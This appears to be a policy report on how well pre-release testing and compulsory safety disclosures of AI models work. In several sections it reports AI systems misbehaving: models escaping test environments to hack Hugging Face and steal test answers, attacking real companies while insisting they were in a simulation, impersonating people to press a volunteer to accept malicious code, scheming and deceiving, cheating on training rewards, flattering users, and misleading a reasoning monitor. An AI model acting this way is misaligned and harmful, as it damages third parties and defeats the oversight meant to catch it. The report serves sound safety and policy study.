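- more computing power while the model works on an answer, which let a small open model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini;
- better tools and software around the model, such as the code browser and debugger in Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown software flaw;
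- restricted assets, such as secret data or specialised equipment, which the developer never had and couldn't have tested.

Users can add much of this capability cheaply. Once somebody publishes a good design for the software around a model, anyone can use it, and the developer may not have found that design before release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of what it can do. Such an estimate is easier to check, but it becomes outdated when computing gets cheaper or someone invents a better tool.

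Future models may also keep learning after release. Today's models mostly don't, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. A model that kept learning could lose some of its safety training while people are using it, and its pre-release test results would soon stop applying.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

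Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. Better training can't supply that missing information, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They would keep red teaming, mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

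Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks such as prompt injection. They accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. They also say it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. So the essay gives little reason to stop measuring a model's error rate.

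A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, disputes the blanket claim that safety is not a property of the model. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes judgement. This seems right for rare and dangerous skills. If a model can break into well-protected computers by itself, every product built on it may have that skill. A company using the model, such as an airline, can restrict the skill but can't remove it, and any stolen copy of the model has it too.

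One of the essay's examples is also less convincing now. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that what a language model tells a would-be bioterrorist is readily available online, and that the hard part is the laboratory work. In 2026 the biologists on Anthropic's panel judged that Mythos 5.1 saves even an expert meaningful time. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, likewise want checks on the whole product in addition to tests of the model.

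The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what a model can do from how it behaves. If testers find a dangerous ability, the model will usually still have it in use. If they don't find one, users with better tools may still do so. Good behaviour in tests is the least reliable guide to behaviour in use, since it can depend on the instructions, the length of the task and whether the model detects that it is being tested.

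### Testing for a particular use

If the setting matters this much, the airline needs its own tests. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation can decide what to test. The organisation asks what worries the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its decisions. It then turns each worry into something evaluators can observe, and decides whether they can test for it before deployment or have to monitor the system in use.

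One example is a rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. A test could compare the software's rankings with those of experts. But busy staff may look only at the names at the top of the list, so the order can affect who gets an interview even if every applicant's score is reasonable. Evaluators would have to watch staff use the software to see whether this happens. Managers might also ask whether the software saves time or creates extra work, which accuracy scores don't measure.

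For the airline, the same exercise might produce a test of how often employees have to reverse the chatbot's refunds. But the rail company is only an illustration, and Holmes and colleagues don't compare failures at organisations that do and don't follow their method. The case for the method is based on the weaknesses of generic tests. Small companies may also find the interviews and observation too expensive.

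### Testing again after an update

The AISI table supports retesting. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who tested GPT-5.5 and assumed that its successors would be at least as safe would have been wrong. Smaller changes matter too. SecureBio found that two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra differed sharply in what they refused.

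A developer that updates its model monthly, and repeats its tests each time to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, needs 2,995 trials without a failure per version, or about 36,000 a year. It takes less work to run the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks and compare the results task by task. Suppose both versions handle 90 of 100 saved refund requests correctly, but the new one fails on five that the old one got right and fixes five others. The average is unchanged, but passengers with the first five kinds of request now get the wrong answer.

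Reusing a saved set of test requests makes it less informative, because developers gradually tune the model to pass it, so testers need to add new requests from recent conversations. The airline also needs to know when the model is updated. If the developer changes the model without notice and keeps the same product name, the airline may learn of the change from its passengers. To protect itself, the airline can use a fixed version, where the developer offers one, and run its own tests before switching to a new one.

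## What has pre-release testing of AI models caught, and what has it missed?

Testers have found serious faults in AI models and their safeguards, and developers have fixed some of them within a day. Every check missed other faults, which users were the first to notice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed that models had attacked real computer systems and real people during tests. Most of the details come from the organisations that ran the tests.

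### Faults that outside testers found

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was working on and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

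CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the two flaws. After more work, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. If it had stopped at its first analysis, it would have reported both bugs as harmless, so testers could easily have met a rule that merely requires a test and still missed the danger.

CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product worked, but it attacked the released version, so this was not quite a pre-release catch. Customers were using a product with both flaws until CAISI found them.

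AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its rules, and AISI then tested again. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole set of safeguards, and it set off many warnings while developing those techniques. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, but a real attacker who set off that many warnings would probably have been banned. These results are good evidence that the safeguards became harder to defeat, but much weaker evidence that fewer people misused the models, which nobody measured.

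CAISI and AISI also tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two institutes found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these. One discovery led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. Such a redesign may also prevent attacks that no tester has thought of, so counting fixed faults may understate the benefit of testing.

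The testers had far more access than a member of the public would. Anthropic gave them versions of the models without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that all this was voluntary.

In another outside test that no law required, Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic's system card attributes most of this behavior to a known fault that made the early version much too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it in May 2025.

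### Catches that changed a training run or a release

Developers can find some faults before they have a finished model to test. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training by getting rewards for tasks it had not really done. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version of the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company also changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

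In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it inspected the tasks. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as being broken or letting a model cheat, and brought them back only after fixing them. Some faults still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms. A law that only required a developer to run the checks would not have prevented reviewers from dismissing the warnings.

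The most consequential catch so far involved the same model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. According to the think tank CEPA, AISI was the only tester outside the United States to get access, and within a week it warned that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. AISI describes its own results more cautiously, as a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

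Here the testers had found an ability that Anthropic couldn't patch as OpenAI had patched ChatGPT Agent, so it could only limit who used the model. The restriction may have prevented serious attacks, but there is no way to count how many. The law's role is also unclear. California already required Anthropic to follow its own safety framework, but no law specifically banned the release of a model with these skills.

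### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

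Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Managers weighed this against good scores and happy users and released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The failure was partly in detection and partly in judgement, because the company overruled a warning from its own testers.

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault. OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and it believes these ratings helped make the model more agreeable. It then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. People who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a trial just as they do in training, so the trial was likely to favor flattery too. The update also combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

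OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. Until then it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. Developers rarely make everyday reliability a condition of release, and OpenAI did so after a public embarrassment. A legal duty to document the tests on GPT-4o might have done little good, because most of the documented results would have been favourable.

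### Faults that did not exist before release

In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's users got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | When it occurred | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
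| Answers contained stray text, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| The model sometimes failed to consider the likeliest next word | Late August until Anthropic undid the change, between 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers tried the models, and it released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations still missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

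A benchmark can miss a fault like the first one. Suppose a model normally gets 90 per cent on a 500-question test, and the system sends 0.8 per cent of the questions, or four, to the wrong server. Even if the model gets all four wrong as a result, its score falls by less than a point. The score would typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance alone, so an engineer looking at the result would have no reason to suspect a fault.

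Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send that user's next messages there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. The risk also depended on whether a customer bought access to the model from Anthropic, Amazon or Google. At the peak, 0.18 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 on Amazon's service went to the wrong server, while on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

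The third fault appeared in August, when Anthropic removed a temporary workaround that it had added in December 2024 for a related bug. Its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. This sensible response didn't prevent another long decline in quality the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product in March and April each affected a different group of users.

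Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves were not at fault. In one change, Anthropic meant Claude Code to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices.

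That bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the version that customers had.

No test of the models before release could have caught these failures, because Anthropic introduced them later. They are also the kind of failure customers mean when they call a product unreliable. Even a thorough report on a model's knowledge of virology does little to help a programmer whose assistant forgets its plan every few minutes.

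### Tests that did harm

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack.

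OpenAI (2026) was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, it reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that protect the public versions. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to steal the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the activity.

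OpenAI's researchers later said that agents had compromised the infrastructure for the company's own cybersecurity tests some weeks before the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not prevent the second breach, whatever it knew about the first at the time.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents within two days. All three involved tests from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access.

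The incidents differed in how the models responded to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it stole from one of them to get into a security company's database. It insisted throughout that it was in a simulation.
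- A research model broke into an unrelated company, but stopped when it realised that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model usually continued, so the good ending may have been luck.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything.

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during an exercise to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses for testing. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it posed as several invented people and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team got an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs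 within an hour.

It is unclear whether a law required these tests, which later led the EU to question OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI ran its test as part of its voluntary work with developers. Anthropic regularly runs similar tests before a release, so these may have counted towards its duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's prototype was for internal use only and may have fallen outside the Act. Either way, a rule that leads to more tests of dangerous skills will also create more opportunities for accidents like these unless testers contain the models better.

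### Had earlier tests given warning?

Earlier tests had shown that the models were capable of such attacks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, cites five sets of tests in which frontier models had found and exploited flaws in realistic systems. AISI had found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would have taken human experts several working days. The security company Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software during a test.

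A smaller instance of the behaviour had already occurred when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task and the model tried to get into the system running the test. Epoch AI accepts that the details of the Hugging Face attack would have been hard to predict. The relevant warnings are also easier to pick out in hindsight. But the ability was already documented, and a laboratory that had read those results had good reason to assume that a model under test might use it.

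AISI largely concedes this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The evaluations did measure what the models could do, but the people running the next ones didn't apply the results to their own safety.

Tests gave much less warning of how the models would behave. Anthropic had described milder versions of the same conduct in earlier system cards, but says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

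Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, the model was much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A regulator who received only the July account would have learned that the test was badly set up, and might not have asked about the model.

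### What testers changed afterwards

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports. Anthropic also suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills until it had new rules for those tests. Testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a permitted solution, tell the model which targets are out of bounds, and watch the run live. AISI adopted similar measures and now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

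OpenAI stopped using the prototype and tightened its controls, accepting that they would slow its research. It also arranged an outside review involving METR, and that review has since been published, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. This suggests that monitoring may not fully make up for what tests miss.

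Better containment makes tests less informative. Testers learned how Mythos 5 treats real people partly because nothing stopped it from reaching them. A model with clear instructions and no outside connection has fewer chances to misbehave, so testers need separate tests to see what it would do without those limits. Anthropic has built some, including a simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so these rates, like some of AISI's, may not apply to real targets.

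### Why nobody can calculate a detection rate

These cases show that tests find faults that developers can fix, but they don't show what share of all faults the tests find. Calculating that share would require knowing the total number of faults, including those nobody has found.

Many faults may remain undiscovered. Anthropic began searching its records only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had made that attack public. Anthropic's first search missed a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. Staff came across it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

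Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic released their accounts of the government testing on the same day in September 2025, and both used them to argue that voluntary cooperation works. Neither had much reason to list weaknesses it had decided not to fix. All the models in these cases come from those two companies. This probably reflects what they disclose more than how their models compare with other developers', since a developer that published nothing would have no recorded failures.

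Testers can estimate how many faults remain with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and a second team, working separately, finds 15, including 5 that the first team also found. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults, so it may have found about a quarter of all the faults. That would put the total at about 60. The two teams have found 30 different faults, which would leave about 30 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the faults that are easy to find.

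CAISI and AISI both tested Anthropic's classifiers, so the data needed for such an estimate may exist. But in its public account, Anthropic doesn't say which team found which weakness, or how many they found in total.

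## Does making tests and documents compulsory change what developers do?

At least one developer that used to publish its safety documents late began publishing them on time after the EU's duties took effect. Nobody has shown that developers also test more because of the law, or that their models fail less. The leading developers were already testing their models and publishing system cards, so the laws could change the practices of other developers the most, but those developers were under pressure from several sources at once.

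### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight promises about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models using both internal and external testers, protect unreleased models from theft, and report what their models could and could not do. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

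In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' eight promises as outsiders. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for an indicator only if it had published evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores before discussing the rest.

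The 16 companies scored an average of 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming that covered every risk in the promise. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations, which is the information an airline would most need before giving its passengers a chatbot to use.

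A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, but only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company with excellent security might have good reasons not to disclose it. Some promises were also poorly suited to a few of the signatories, which hardly develop their own models. We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, but they may already have been doing the same work before they were asked to promise it.

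The next round of commitments was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. xAI's was only a draft, which the company said it would finish within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August.

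In 2025, even companies with long-standing safety teams released several prominent models without a system card or published the card only after release.

| Model or product | Release | System card or model card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
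| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Six weeks later |

Google said the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was not a frontier model, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Both companies could say they had kept their word because they decided what counted as a release or a frontier model. A law that defines those terms removes some of that freedom, which is probably its clearest advantage over a promise.

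### What changed once the duties began

xAI is the closest thing to a natural experiment. When it released Grok 4 without a card, the EU's duties were still three weeks away. Its next models, Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November, had cards on the day of release. By then xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and the Act applied to any new model it put on the European market.

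The timing is equally consistent with a legal effect and with embarrassment, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4 in July. The new cards were also short, so they are better evidence of a change in xAI's publishing schedule than of a change in its testing.

It is even harder to credit the law for fuller reports. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its card for Claude Opus 4 was already about 120 pages in May 2025, before the EU's or California's requirements applied.

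The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods. Before SB 53 took effect, this would have been a dispute about the company's good faith. Losing such a dispute could now lead to a fine, although companies still write the frameworks they are held to.

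That gives developers a reason to write less demanding commitments, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks this has already happened. He accused Anthropic of being the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its safety policy, with nothing binding about models used inside the company. He also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

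Calvin's account is plausible, because a company that can be fined for violating one document will want to put its more ambitious commitments in another. But the account covers only one company, and the two frameworks share their main thresholds. The company might also have dropped its commitment to stop without any law, as competition increased.

Other pressures make it difficult to credit the law with any improvement in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain attacks by their own models over the summer. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which gives it separate legal reasons to describe its risks carefully. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that hires one this month can't be doing so only because Illinois will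 require it in 2028. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

### The transparency index

The longest series of measurements comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data, labour and computing power used to build its main model, the model itself and its evaluations, and what happens once people use it. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

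| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that developers prepared for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Developers' reports, or the researchers' own search for six of the 13 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one.

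Part of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six developers, including Anthropic, and developers that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Adding low scorers such as xAI also lowered the average, but this can't explain the whole fall, because six developers from the 2024 edition lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral).

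Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training. It no longer did so in 2025, although it remained one of the top three.

Developers usually publish evaluation results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out that the models had memorised the answers.

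Signatories of the EU's code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code changed what companies disclose, because the researchers finished scoring before October 2025, within two months of the EU duties taking effect, and companies that were already fairly open may have been readier to sign. The 2025 edition is more useful as a baseline. A later edition would provide better evidence if scores rose mainly on the items that the laws require.

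A high score doesn't mean the model is reliable, either. A developer could get every point for describing its evaluations and still sell a chatbot that invents refund rules.

### Are the documents accurate?

A compulsory document that misleads its readers may be worse than no document, and outsiders can rarely check whether one is misleading. METR has been able to check some of Anthropic's published risk reports because the company let it compare them with confidential material. Much of what these reports contain goes beyond what the law requires.

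In the first check, METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to support much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had come out since. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable about a separate document on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged its evidence "generally clearly represented".

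The August report raised a subtler problem, because its public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the pace it treats as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was also just below two and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But there Anthropic added that it was plausible the company had passed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

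The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was the most useful thing a regulator could have learned, given how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed, though she did not present this as METR's official finding. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

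Part of the trouble is that the estimates are too imprecise to establish which side of the threshold of 2 a company is on, though much in the framework depends on this. METR's estimate, from a composite of many benchmarks, was about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A developer that has to report "crossed" or "not crossed" will be tempted to resolve the doubt in its own favour.

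METR's correction also came nearly four months after the date that the report covered, and the public cannot check much of the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR reviewed another part of the August report using only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

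The same August report contained admissions that no outsider could have forced. For 11 months, Anthropic had run its contractors' chats with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, without the filters that block help with biological weapons (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises many of the report's arguments but credits the company for disclosing so much that it didn't have to. It is unclear whether Anthropic would be as candid if penalties were heavier. A company that expects a fine for each admission has a reason to disclose less, unless it expects a larger fine for omissions.

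### A disclosure law that few employers followed

New York City has made audits and disclosure compulsory for a different kind of AI, software that screens job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain screening software must commission a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software.

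In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, searching as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The rest did not necessarily break the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null" compliance. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such software, has decided that a recruiter's brief review of each application exempts its software, or is ignoring the law.

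The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so complaints were bound to be rare. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the right agency. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

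The frontier AI laws should do better on the first of these problems, because they apply to a few famous companies and a threshold based on computing power leaves less room for a developer to decide that it isn't covered. Journalists notice within hours when a new frontier model appears without a system card, but they can't tell whether the developer skipped a test or ran it carelessly. To catch those failures, the laws depend on an official who knows what to look for, as New York's law did.

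### Does anyone use the documents?

Today's system cards developed from model cards, which researchers have studied for longer. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, using data from 2022. About three-quarters included some information on how the model was trained. Only about one in six had a section on limitations, and about the same share had one on evaluation. Volunteers and researchers wrote most of these cards, so the figures show past practice and don't describe frontier developers. Still, when documentation was voluntary, people described how they had built a model far more often than where it fails.

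In an experiment within the same study, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. Some users were probably reading the cards, or were at least reassured by their length. The cards did not change the models themselves, and download counts don't show whether the new users picked a suitable model, which is what an airline would want a card to help it do.

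More recent work suggests that the information would often be too incomplete to help. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published test results into one format, covering 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Of these results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. The typical benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation that the researchers wanted.

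Where outside testers and developers had both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside testers had filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers none. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent slightly over half the time. Some settings may be missing from the databases because developers described them in long PDFs that the tool doesn't capture, though a busy customer might well miss them there too.

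Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff about which details were essential to their work. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead collected 217 separate items of information from the existing documentation of 240 popular projects. They sorted the items into eight groups and asked whether the result would be easier to read and help people compare models.

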